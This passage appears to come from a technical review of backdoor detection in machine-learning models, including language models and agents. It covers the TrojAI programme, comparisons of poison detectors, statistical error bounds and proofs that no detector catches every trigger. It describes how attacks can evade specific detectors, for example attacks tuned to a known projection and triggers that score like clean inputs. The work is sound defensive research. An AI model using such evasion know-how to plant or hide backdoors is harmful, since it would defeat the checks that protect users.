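MNTD tests whole models rather than individual inputs. Xu and colleagues prefer this because a user has to test a model only once, whereas an input detector slows down every request. A comparable collection for an input detector would require the same backdoored models, plus triggered inputs to run through each one. Training the 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours when they were small networks that read handwritten digits. Training that many large language models would take far more computation.

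### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised collection of backdoored models comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report on the programme, which began in 2020. The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

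The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. For most detection rounds, the evaluators divided the models into three sets. They published the training models with labels so research teams could develop detectors. They kept the test models on computers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the teams' programs ran without network access. Since a team could submit a new program about every 12 hours, it could gradually tune its detector to the test set without seeing it. The evaluators used a third, holdout set to measure how much this had happened.

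Over time they released fewer training models, to encourage detectors that need little adjustment.

| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

This is a stricter test than most published detectors undergo. But the evaluators built each round's models first and split them into training and test sets afterwards, so in the large early rounds a test model usually had a kind of trigger that also occurred in the training set. A good result in those rounds shows that a detector works on new models, but is only weak evidence that it works on new trigger types. For changes larger than a new trigger type, Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work for image recognition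 often fail for language, and that teams needed significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

Even this collection has gaps. For images it includes coloured polygons, triggers that work only in a certain position or colour, and filters that tint the whole picture, but for text it includes only words and short phrases. Reese and colleagues say the programme did not explore text triggers with a global effect, the counterpart of a tinted picture. The collection therefore lacks style and syntax triggers, two of the four types in the SAFER experiments.

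Attack samples can also be too easy to detect. One of the programme's language-model triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often during fine-tuning that the model completed it whenever a prompt ended in "mercury", which revealed the backdoor. The evaluators noticed this and changed how they made the models. A defender who had calibrated on the earlier models would have expected real attacks to be just as easy to detect.

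The programme's main measure also provides little information about error bounds. The programme first scored the probabilities that detectors assigned, but these were poorly calibrated even when the yes-or-no answers were mostly right. It eventually switched to the AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks models, whereas bounding an error rate also requires a threshold. Like MNTD, the detection rounds tested whole models rather than inputs.

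### Which attack is hardest depends on the detector

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that which attacks are hard to detect depends on the detector, so a defender may not be able to collect a few hard ones and reuse them for every detector. They compared how well their method, Telltale, and two earlier ones, ASSET and CT, found poisoned images in a training set. One attack, Narcissus, uses an optimised trigger and leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. The other is a partial backdoor, which works only if the triggered input also belongs to a certain class. Here the trigger made the model classify airplanes as automobiles but had no effect on most other images.

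| Method | Narcissus: poisoned images found | Narcissus: FPR | Partial backdoor: poisoned images found | Partial backdoor: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.7% | 1.5% | 73.4% | 37.5% |
| CT | 12.0% | 8.3% | 96.8% | 2.4% |
| Telltale | 95.5% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 0.5% |

A defender would prefer ASSET to CT after collecting only Narcissus samples, but would prefer CT after collecting only partial backdoors. The exact figures may be somewhat unreliable because the comparison comes from the paper that introduced Telltale, and because the Narcissus attack poisoned only 0.05% of the data, about 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. But the differences between ASSET and CT are too large for these reasons to explain.

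Poisoned images can have a lower or higher training loss than clean ones, depending on the attack. Training loss measures how badly the model fits a sample's label. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, images with an ordinary white-square backdoor had a lower loss than clean images throughout training. Images poisoned with a partial backdoor often had a higher loss than clean images, and those poisoned with Narcissus always did. A detector that treats low loss as suspicious would therefore rate Narcissus samples as less suspicious than clean images.

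The ordinary and partial backdoors in this comparison used the same white square as their trigger. A description of a collection therefore needs to include the rule that activates each backdoor as well as the trigger type.

*IDEA* found a similar pattern for inputs received during use. It planted five families of visual trigger in agents and compared detectors at a target false positive rate of 1%. Patch, Popup and TypeText use a fixed icon or banner. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole screen. Grounding puts an icon at a random position and makes the agent click it. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each of three detectors caught.

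| Detector | Patch | Popup | TypeText | Adaptive-Blend | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 89.1% | 53.2% |
| Cosine spectrum | 35.6% | 61.2% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
| IDEA | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 89.8% | 96.2% |

Grounding attacks were the hardest family to detect with the Mahalanobis distance and nearly the easiest with the cosine spectrum, another score based on the agent's internal state. A Mahalanobis threshold that accepts 99% of clean steps misses one Patch attack in a thousand but nearly half of all Grounding attacks, so calibrating on Patch attacks would badly underestimate how many Grounding attacks get through.

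Attack samples can mislead a defender even when used only to choose a detection rule. IDEA combines two measurements. The first is high when removing a region of the screen changes the agent's internal state unusually much, and the second is high when changing the user's instruction changes that state unusually little. On the four attack families other than Grounding, a rule that uses only the first measurement catches 97.6% of attacks on average, compared with 97.4% for IDEA's full rule. A defender without Grounding samples would therefore choose the simpler rule, which catches only 43.5% of Grounding attacks.

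### Pooling the samples or using the hardest type

Suppose a defender has collected ten types of attack, with 100 samples of each. The simplest way to use them is to pool all 1,000 and compute each input's p-value from its rank in the pool. These p-values are valid if real attacks come in the same mixture, with a tenth of each type, but they can be far from valid if the attacker uses only one type.

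Let *p* be the pooled p-value of an input and *p*ⱼ its p-value from the samples of type *j* alone. The number of type-*j* samples that score no higher than the input cannot exceed the number in the whole pool, so

101 × *p*ⱼ ≤ 1,001 × *p*.

If the pooled p-value is at most 0.01, *p*ⱼ is therefore at most about 0.099. For an attack of type *j*, this can happen with a probability of up to 9.9% instead of 1%, which makes the guarantee almost ten times weaker. Randomly drawn triggers like those of Xu and colleagues are also a pool, so a detector can do well on them on average and still do badly on one pattern that an attacker chooses.

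The defender can instead compute a p-value for each attack type and use the largest. An input looks clean only if its score is low compared with every type. If the input is an attack of type *j*, the largest p-value can be at most *t* only if *p*ⱼ is at most *t*, which happens with probability at most *t*.

The proof of the FAR bound also applies here. Each type's p-value rises with the score, so the largest p-value does too, and BH still accepts every input below some cut-off. For a real attack of type *j*, the argument about ranks applies to the samples of type *j* while the other samples stay fixed. The FAR is therefore at most *q* × *m*₀/*m* for any mixture of the collected types the attacker uses.

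As with a single type, the bound also holds for independent inputs if the real attacks score higher than the samples, but here they only need to score higher than the samples of one collected type. The collection therefore doesn't need to include anything that resembles the real attack, but it must include an attack that is at least as hard to detect. The new trigger shapes that MNTD detected more easily than familiar patches would be harmless in this sense.

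Which attacks are hard to detect depends on the detection score. In the IDEA experiments, a collection would have to include Grounding for the Mahalanobis distance and Adaptive-Blend for the cosine spectrum. A defender who changes detectors has to check the collection again.

The two approaches differ greatly when hard attacks are rare in the collection. In the earlier example with 20% attacks and a BH level of 0.1, suppose nine of the ten collected types have a mean score of 4, one hard type has a mean of 1.5, and the attacker uses only the hard type. With very large samples, the results are as follows.

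| Calibration | Cut-off | Clean inputs accepted | Attacks accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2.03 | 98% | 70% | 15% |
| Largest p-value | −0.42 | 34% | 3% | 2% |

Pooling violates the false-discovery-rate bound. Using the largest p-value satisfies it but refuses two-thirds of the clean inputs. Dividing the BH level by about ten would also make pooling satisfy the bound, but this is always at least as strict as using the largest p-value.

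Every type also needs enough samples of its own. The largest p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the size of the smallest group. If the defender has only five samples of a newly discovered attack, the largest p-value for any input is at least 1/6, and BH at level 0.1 accepts nothing. BH needs at least nine samples of each type to accept even a batch in which every input looks perfectly clean.

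### The price of a hard attack

The loss of clean inputs follows from a simple condition. Let *F*₀(*c*) be the share of clean inputs that score at most *c*, *F*₁(*c*) the same share for attacks, and π the share of inputs that are attacks. If the calibration attacks match the real ones and the samples are large, BH at level *q* uses the highest cut-off *c* for which

*F*₁(*c*) / *F*₀(*c*) ≤ *q*(1 − π) / (1 − *q*π).

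With *q* = 0.1 and π = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.082. The BH cut-off must therefore accept attacks at no more than about a twelfth of the rate at which it accepts clean inputs. The closer the attacks are to clean data, the lower this cut-off has to be.

| Mean score of the attacks | AUC | Clean inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 34% |
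| 1 | 0.76 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | about 2 in a million |
| 0 | 0.50 | none |

Some real attacks fall in the lower half of this table. One is SIG, against which the SCM score had an AUC of 0.76 on traffic signs. If the scores were normally distributed, a defender who calibrated on SIG would accept about one clean input in twenty. Attacks that are harder to detect also require more calibration samples. For a mean of 1, BH accepts only about 4% of all inputs, so the smallest possible p-value must be below about 0.004, which requires around 245 attack samples for calibration. With 99 samples, BH would usually accept nothing.

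Some of this loss is avoidable. Not every input with a trigger sets off the backdoor, and those that fail may score like clean inputs. Suppose the calibration attacks have a mean of 4, except for a tenth that fail and score like clean inputs. In large samples, BH then accepts nothing, because the share of calibration attacks below any cut-off is at least a tenth of the share of clean inputs below it, and the condition allows only about a twelfth. If only 5% fail, BH accepts 98% of clean inputs.

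Triggered samples that fail to set off the backdoor are common enough to matter. When Gao and colleagues tested ISSBA, an attack with an imperceptible trigger, the model did not assign 14% of the triggered images to the attacker's class. Of the 14 ISSBA samples that Telltale missed in the training data, nine had no backdoor effect. A defender should therefore keep only the samples that set off the backdoor, as *IDEA* did when it counted 908 of 1,000 Grounding steps as attacks.

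Raising the BH level to 0.5 also makes BH accept more clean inputs, and has the same effect as adding clean samples did in the earlier example. With a mean attack score of 1.5, BH would then accept 89% of clean inputs instead of 34%, but also 40% of attacks instead of 3%.

Neither remedy helps when attacks score exactly like clean inputs. In that case, a fifth of the inputs below any cut-off are attacks, so keeping the FAR at 2% requires accepting nothing. Theorems on undetectable triggers give conditions under which an attacker can make attacks this hard to distinguish from clean data.

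## Proofs that no detector works against every trigger

Attacks can escape detection even when they differ almost completely from clean data, because the defender doesn't know where to look for the difference. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* proves this for detectors that have to work against every attack.

### One detector for every attack

The paper first considers detecting backdoors in whole models. Someone trains a model on *N* samples, each consisting of an input and its label. With probability one half, all the samples come from a clean distribution *P*₀. Otherwise, an attacker replaces each sample, with probability γ, by one from a backdoor distribution *P*ᵦ. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean samples and must decide which of the two happened. In sample detection, it also receives a new input and must decide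 whether that input came from *P*₀ or *P*ᵦ.

A universal detector keeps its error probability at or below a level α for every pair of distributions in a very broad class. Nobody can distinguish two identical distributions, so the paper requires the distributions in each pair to have a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If β is 0.001, some set of samples contains at least 99.9% of backdoored samples and at most 0.1% of clean ones. A defender who knew that set could recognise nearly every backdoored sample.

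The paper assumes that the defender has the complete training data instead of just the model, and knows *P*₀ exactly instead of having a few clean samples. This is more than a real defender would have, and if detection is impossible even then, it is also impossible with less information. Only a defender who also knows *P*ᵦ faces a choice between two known distributions, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma solves.

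### A secret list of samples

The proof constructs an attack that this well-informed defender cannot detect:

1. Let the clean distribution be uniform over *K* possible samples.
2. The attacker draws *M* samples from the clean distribution and keeps the list secret. All backdoored samples come from this list. If *M* is at most β*K*, the list contains at most a share β of all possible samples, which satisfies the distance requirement.
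3. To a defender who doesn't know the list, a random entry from it looks like any other draw from the clean distribution. Only repeated entries can give the attack away.
4. If no entry occurs twice, the backdoored training set has exactly the same distribution as a clean one. Repeats are unlikely when *M* is much larger than *N*².
5. Averaged over all possible lists, the error probability of any detector is therefore at least ½ exp(−*N*²/(*M* − *N*)). For at least one list, the detector does no better than this average.

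If the number of possible samples is infinite, the attacker can make the list as long as necessary, and no universal detector can guarantee a lower error probability than guessing. If *K* is finite, a universal detector with error probability α requires

*N* ≥ −*L*/2 + √( *L*²/4 + (β*K* − 1)*L* ), where *L* = ln(1/(2α)).

For large *K*, this is roughly √(β*KL*). The bound does not depend on the number of extra clean samples, so collecting more doesn't help. The paper evaluates the bound for several data sets with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

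| Data set | Possible samples | Training samples needed, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST in black and white (handwritten digits) | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | at least 10²¹·⁸⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | at least 10¹³·⁵¹ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | at least 10⁶·³⁵ | 10¹ |

Iris contains 150 flowers, more than the 60 or so that the formula requires, but this only means that the theorem does not rule out universal detection there. A second theorem in the paper gives a number of training samples that is enough for detection. Its detector compares how often each possible sample occurs in the training data with the clean distribution. The sufficient number is about 26,500 for ten possible samples and γ = 0.1, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for Iris. The paper is therefore right that universal detection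 works only for very small alphabets, meaning very few possible samples, and the alphabets for which it proves success are much smaller than that of Iris.

### How much the theorem rules out

The figures for images include every pattern of pixels as a possible sample, although nearly all such patterns are noise. Counting only realistic photographs would make the figures far smaller, but the argument would still work. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a list of 10¹³ images keeps the error probability above 49.98%. The distance requirement holds as long as no single image has a probability above 10⁻¹⁶, which is easily true of photographs.

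A more serious objection is that the attack in the proof need not do any harm. The samples on the list are clean and have their usual labels, so a model trained on them would probably behave normally. The paper's definition of a backdoor requires only that *P*ᵦ be far from *P*₀, not that the model misbehave. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a universal detector for backdoors that have to change a model's behaviour.

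*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* also constructs a harmful attack, but only against a much weaker detector. The data are two classes of points in a plane, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The detector multiplies each point by its label, 1 or −1, projects the result onto one fixed direction and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the projections with their clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction shifts half of 150 training points and reverses their labels so that the projections keep the same distribution. The attack moves the boundary between the classes substantially, but the detector misses it, with a p-value of 0.24. A detector that used the second coordinate would easily detect the attack, because the product of label and coordinate averages 1 for clean points and about −2.5 for backdoored ones. Unlike the secret list,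 which works against all detectors, this attack requires knowledge of the detector.

The result for single inputs follows from the one for models by treating the new input as one more training sample. If the number of possible samples is infinite, the error probability is at least the smaller of the probability that the model and input are both clean and the probability that both are backdoored. If these are 50% and 20%, a universal detector can't guarantee an error below 20%, which accepting every input already achieves.

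The proof also shows that, against the worst attack, the false positive rate on clean models and the miss rate add up to at least nearly 100%. A detector that flags 5% of clean inputs will miss about 95% of some attack's inputs. The bounds on false alarms still hold for such a detector. The result makes precise Xian and colleagues' remark that detection can't be guaranteed without some assumption about the backdoor.

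The theorem still allows a detector to work against a restricted class of triggers, such as the small, noise-resistant triggers covered by Xiang and colleagues' guarantee. The paper that proves the theorem calls such methods adversary-aware and argues that designers should state their assumptions about the attack, since an attacker can adapt to a published defence.

It also criticizes nearly all studies for testing their detectors only on backdoored models and not reporting false positive rates on clean ones. Most models in use are probably clean, and their false positive rates may differ. Suppose a company screens inputs for 100 models, one of which has a backdoor. If the false positive rate is 1% on the backdoored model but 3% on the others, the company will get about three times as many false alarms as it would expect from testing the backdoored model. Calibrating separately on each model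 would avoid the problem.

### What clean samples can teach

A defender who has the training data and some clean samples must decide whether the two came from the same distribution. This is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the problem of recognising data unlike those seen in training. It is learnable for a set of distribution pairs if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error on every pair as the number of clean samples grows. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* proves that a defender with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows both *P*₀ and *P*ᵦ exactly when OOD detection on whole training sets is learnable for the set of pairs the defender might face.

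*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that OOD detection is not learnable in general if clean and novel data may overlap. If they never overlap, detection is learnable with fully connected neural networks only when the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that for points in ordinary space, a lack of overlap does not guarantee learnability, whatever kind of classifier is used. The gaps between the clean samples a defender has seen could contain either more clean data or attacks.

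Garov and Chaudhuri also show that an additional assumption can make the problem solvable. If every novel input lies farther than a known distance τ from all possible clean inputs, the defender can reject any input farther than τ from every clean sample. This rule never accepts a novel input, so the FAR is zero, and it rejects fewer clean inputs as the defender collects more samples. The problem can also be learnable when clean and novel data do not overlap and the probability densities are smooth.

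This bounds the FAR using clean data alone, but it depends on an assumption about the attack that clean data cannot test. A faint trigger may move an input by less than τ, and attacks such as TaCT are designed to keep the model's internal representations close to those of clean inputs. The rule also needs very many clean samples when the data have many dimensions. If τ is 0.1 and clean inputs fill a square with sides of length 1, covering the square takes at least 32 samples, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes at least 3.9 billion.

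### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

The impossibility theorem concerns attacks that someone who knew the backdoor distribution could recognise. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that triggers may not even be clearly different from natural features of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. When they added a hat to other pictures, the resulting model tended to classify them as cats. The altered training pictures are correctly labelled and fairly realistic, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

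An attacker may not even need to alter the data. A model trained on the original ImageNet will often answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. By most definitions, Khaddaj and colleagues note, this would count as a backdoor. They conclude that every defence has to make assumptions, and they find four kinds in existing work:

- Backdoored and clean examples lie apart in the model's internal representation.
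- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size.
- Backdoored examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.
- The clean data contain enough common, informative features for a model to do well without relying on rare ones.

Attackers can violate each of the first three assumptions, and the fourth is unrealistic for many data sets because rare examples matter for accuracy.

They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. To measure this, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. In seven of eight experiments, the estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where the attacker had poisoned 5%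 of the images, the AUC was only 0.61. Each subset was half the training set and contained so many poisoned images that one more barely changed the model's output, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the training set raised the AUC to 0.99.

The defence then removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model. The new model's accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. But most of the removed images were clean. In the experiments with 1.5% poisoned images, the defence removed 10% of the data, so at least 85% of the removals were wrong. Losing clean training images lowers accuracy only a little, but a service that wrongly turned away customers at that rate would soon have to shut down.

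Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that if it fails, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This is a reasonable way to define the problem, but it doesn't protect a user from a weaker trigger that still works.

### Two worlds with the same scores

The difficulty is easier to see for the FAR, where it doesn't depend on infinite alphabets. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive in one of two possible worlds. In World A, 20% are attacks, and half of those attacks score exactly like clean inputs. In World B, 10% are attacks, and all of them score differently from clean inputs.

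| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Attacks that score like clean inputs | 1,000 | 0 |
| Attacks that stand out | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inputs with ordinary scores | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| FAR after removing the inputs that stand out | 11.1% | 0% |

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, with nine-tenths of inputs following the clean distribution and one-tenth standing out from it. A clean calibration set also looks the same in both. The defender therefore cannot determine which world is real from any amount of additional clean data or unlabelled traffic.

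A method that uses only these scores therefore behaves identically in both worlds. In World A, one in nine inputs is an attack at every ordinary score, so a stricter threshold doesn't lower the FAR. To guarantee an FAR of at most 5%, the method would have to accept nothing in at least 55% of batches. It would do the same in World B, where it could safely accept 9,000 inputs.

### Estimating the share of attacks

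Statisticians describe this as a problem of identifying mixture proportions, the shares of the different groups in a mixed sample. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, consider a clean sample and an unlabelled sample with distribution

*P* = (1 − π)*P*₀ + π*P*₁,

where π is the share of novelties and *P*₁ is their distribution. For any γ between 0 and 1 − π, one can also write

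*P* = (1 − π − γ)*P*₀ + (π + γ)*P*₁′, with *P*₁′ = (π*P*₁ + γ*P*₀)/(π + γ).

This reclassifies some clean-looking inputs as novelties. In World B, where π = 0.1, choosing γ = 0.1 gives World A, in which half the attacks follow the clean distribution. With γ = 0.9, every input is an attack. Even knowing *P*₀ and *P* exactly does not rule out this reclassification.

The usual way around this problem is to assume that *P*₁ is not itself a mixture containing a positive share of *P*₀. Blanchard and colleagues call such a *P*₁ a proper novelty distribution, and a similar condition in multiple testing is called purity. Under this assumption, only one share of attacks is possible, the smallest one consistent with the data. That share is 10% here, which is correct in World B. In World A the assumption is false, and a defender who relies on it will report an FAR of zero when the true figure is 11.1%.

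Without the condition, the defender can still find a lower bound on π, the share of attacks. If a rule accepts a share *a*₀ of clean inputs and a share *a* of all inputs, π is at least 1 − *a*/*a*₀. For example, suppose a threshold accepts 95% of clean inputs and none of the inputs that stand out. It then accepts 85.5% of the traffic in either world, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.855/0.95, or 10%.

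A lower bound on π is enough to limit the false discovery rate but not the FAR. In large batches, the two rates are

FDR = (1 − π)(1 − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*) and FAR = 1 − (1 − π)*a*₀/*a*.

A larger π lowers the FDR and raises the FAR. Setting π to its lower bound of 10% gives an FDR of 31%, which is exact in World B and above the true 28% in World A. The same setting gives a FAR of zero, the lowest possible value. To bound the FAR from above, the defender needs an upper bound on π.

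Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound holds for all distributions, even if the novelties are proper, except when the number of possible observations is finite. Suppose attacks score like clean inputs except that they never fall in a narrow range where one in a billion clean scores falls. Their distribution is proper, because any mixture that included clean inputs would sometimes produce a score in that range. But a defender with a few million scores has almost no chance of noticing the gap. An estimate of π will eventually approach the truth as the samples grow, but nobody can say in advance how many scores are enough.

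A defender who wants to bound the FAR without attack samples therefore needs a stronger assumption about how much attack scores differ from clean ones, as SAFER does. The alternative is to use information from outside the scores. If people could determine which of 100 randomly chosen inputs with ordinary scores were attacks, they would expect to find about 11 in World A and none in World B.

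## SAFER and the attempt to do without attack samples

SAFER tries to bound the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of attacks among accepted inputs, using clean calibration data and an unlabelled batch of test inputs. Instead of using attack samples, Hu and colleagues assume that no backdoored input ever ranks among the cleanest-looking tenth. If that is true, the defender can use the number of inputs in that tenth to work out how many clean inputs the whole batch contains.

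Readers can easily mistake a reported FAR of 0.1 for a miss rate. Hu and colleagues' introduction suggests that meaning, and *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)* (2022) uses it. A reader who interprets SAFER's FAR this way will think that it stops nine attacks in ten, when it may stop little more than half.

### From scores to probabilities

Hu and colleagues treat each input in the batch as a random draw, clean with probability *C* and backdoored with probability 1 − *C*. If *g*(*s*) is the density of clean scores at *s* and *f*(*s*) is the density of all scores in the batch, the probability that an input with score *s* is clean is

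*C* × *g*(*s*) / *f*(*s*).

For example, suppose 80% of inputs are clean, the clean density at some score is 0.05 and the overall density there is 0.08. An input with that score is clean with probability 0.8 × 0.05/0.08, or 50%. The formula doesn't contain the density of attack scores, which is why the method seems to need no attack samples. Huo and colleagues use the same kind of probability in their rule for accepting inputs as they arrive, but estimate it from labelled data.

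The defender estimates *g* from the clean calibration set and *f* from the batch, both with a weighted average of histograms. SAFER uses half of the clean data to build the score and the other half for calibration, which avoids the problem of using the same inputs for both.

That leaves *C*, the share of clean inputs. For each test input, the defender computes the share of calibration inputs that look more suspicious. This is essentially the conformal p-value for the hypothesis that the input is clean. Among clean inputs it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them get a p-value above 0.9. The estimate of *C* is

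*Ĉ* = (number of test inputs with a p-value above λ) / (*m*(1 − λ)),

where *m* is the size of the batch and λ is 0.9. If 240 of 3,000 test inputs have a p-value above 0.9, they should be a tenth of the clean inputs. The batch then contains about 2,400 clean inputs, and *Ĉ* is 80%.

### The acceptance rule

SAFER sorts the batch by estimated probability of being clean, highest first, and accepts as many inputs as it can while keeping their average estimated attack probability at or below a target α. Suppose six inputs have estimated attack probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.60. The average is 0.09 for the first five and 0.175 for all six, so with a target of 0.1 SAFER accepts five, including one with an estimated one-in-four chance of being an attack.

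Sorting inputs by their probability of being an attack, instead of by score, can catch attacks that a threshold misses. Suppose all attacks score between the 70th and 80th percentiles of clean scores. A detector that flags only inputs above the 95th percentile will miss them all. In a batch of 8,000 clean inputs and 2,000 attacks, this band contains 2,800 inputs, while clean data alone would put only 800 there. SAFER gives each input in the band a 71% probability of being an attack and can hold them back while accepting inputs with higher scores.

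Like Huo and colleagues' rule, however, SAFER limits only the average, so it accepts as many inputs as the target allows. Suppose the score separates the 8,000 clean inputs from the 2,000 attacks perfectly, so every attack has an estimated attack probability of 1. Accepting all the clean inputs leaves the estimated FAR at zero. SAFER then accepts 889 attacks, or 44% of them, because 889/8,889 is 10%. A better detector would not reduce this share. A separate limit for each input would help here too. In the example with the narrow band, rejecting every input with an attack probability above 50% would block every attack and still accept 90% of clean inputs.

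### The asymptotic theorem

Hu and colleagues prove that the true FAR is at most α plus an error term that shrinks to zero as the calibration set and the batch grow. The proof has three steps:

1. If the probabilities were exact, the FAR would equal the expected average attack probability among accepted inputs.
2. SAFER keeps the estimated average at or below α by construction, so the true FAR can exceed α only by as much as the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones.
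3. This difference depends on the errors in *g*, *f* and *C*. The histogram estimates of *g* and *f* converge to the true densities if those are smooth and bounded. *Ĉ* converges to *C* if no attack has a p-value above λ.

Only the last condition limits how clean the attacks may look, so the theorem depends on it much as the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) bound on the FAR depends on representative attack samples.

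One lemma in step 3 also uses a lower bound on the density of clean scores, but the stated assumptions give a lower bound only for the mixture density. This gap looks easy to repair because the proof needs the bound only near the score where the cleanest-looking tenth begins.

The error term shrinks slowly. For the smoothest densities the theorem covers, it is the sum of two terms of the form *n*^(−1/4) × √(ln *n*), each multiplied by an unknown constant. In one term, *n* is the size of the calibration set, and in the other it is the size of the batch. For *n* = 3,000, the expression is 0.38 before it is multiplied by the constant. Reducing it to 0.01 would require about 60 billion inputs. The actual error may be far smaller, since such proofs often use crude inequalities, but the theorem gives no useful numerical bound for a batch of realistic size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SAFER's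 behaviour in finite samples is less well understood.

### An estimate that errs in the wrong direction

The estimate of *C* comes from ordinary multiple testing, where statisticians use it to make BH less strict. *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) traces it to a 1982 paper by Schweder and Spjøtvoll, but it is usually named after Storey, who wrote *A direct approach to false discovery rates* (2002). BH's bound on the false discovery rate (FDR) is *q* times the share of true null hypotheses, so a user who knew this share was 80% could run BH at level *q*/0.8 and reject more hypotheses with the same guarantee.

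The estimate tends to be too high. Let *v* be the probability that an attack gets a p-value above λ. A clean input does so with probability 1 − λ, so the expected share of the batch above λ is *C*(1 − λ) + (1 − *C*)*v*. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the expected value of the estimate, if the calibration set is large:

*C* + (1 − *C*)*v* / (1 − λ).

The second term is the bias, which is never negative. *Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024) derives the same expression from the law of large numbers. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) points out that the bias disappears if the p-values of false null hypotheses cannot exceed the cut. SAFER makes this assumption about attacks.

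In Storey's method, the bias errs on the safe side. He uses the estimated share of true nulls to estimate how many rejections are wrong, so if that share is too high, his estimate of the FDR is too high as well. In one of his simulations, with 1,000 tests and λ = 0.5, the true share of nulls was 80% and the average estimate was 80.9%. The average estimate of the FDR was 9.9%, slightly above the true 9.7%.

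In SAFER, the same bias makes the error rate look lower than it is. The share of clean inputs appears in the numerator of each input's probability of being clean, so overestimating that share makes every input look safer and lets more attacks through. The same asymmetry between the FDR and the FAR appeared in Blanchard and colleagues' setting.

If attacks score exactly like clean inputs, *v* is 1 − λ and the estimate is 100% on average for any λ. If 20% of inputs are attacks, SAFER then accepts every input and estimates an FAR of 0, while the true FAR is 0.20.

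Less extreme cases follow from a short calculation. If SAFER accepts a share *a*₀ of clean inputs and a share *a* of all inputs, the estimated FAR is 1 − *Ĉ* × *a*₀/*a* and the true one is 1 − *C* × *a*₀/*a*. When the estimated FAR is exactly α, the true FAR is therefore

1 − (1 − α) × *C*/*Ĉ*.

Accepting the whole batch makes *a*₀/*a* equal to one, so the estimated FAR is 1 − *Ĉ*. With a target of 10%, SAFER accepts the whole batch once the estimated clean share reaches 90%. If the true share is 80%, this happens when only 5% of attacks rank among the cleanest-looking tenth. World A in the earlier example of two worlds with the same scores is exactly at this point, since half of its attacks score like clean inputs.

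The next table uses the same normal curves as the earlier examples, with clean scores centred on 0, a standard deviation of 1, 20% attacks, a target of 10% and very large samples.

| Mean score of attacks | Attacks in the cleanest-looking tenth | Estimated clean share | Clean inputs accepted | Attacks accepted | Estimated FAR | True FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost none | 80% | 99.99% | 44% | 10% | 10% |
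| 2 | 0.05% | 80.1% | 97% | 44% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 82.3% | 82% | 47% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 87.5% | 89% | 76% | 10% | 17.7% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

For attacks with a mean of 2, SAFER does very well by its own measure. BH with matching attack samples accepted only 65% of clean inputs at this mean, though it also kept the FAR at 2%. As attacks become harder to detect, the true FAR rises, while the estimated FAR falls in the last two rows. The estimate is lowest when the detector is useless, so it would falsely reassure a defender who looked only at the estimate.

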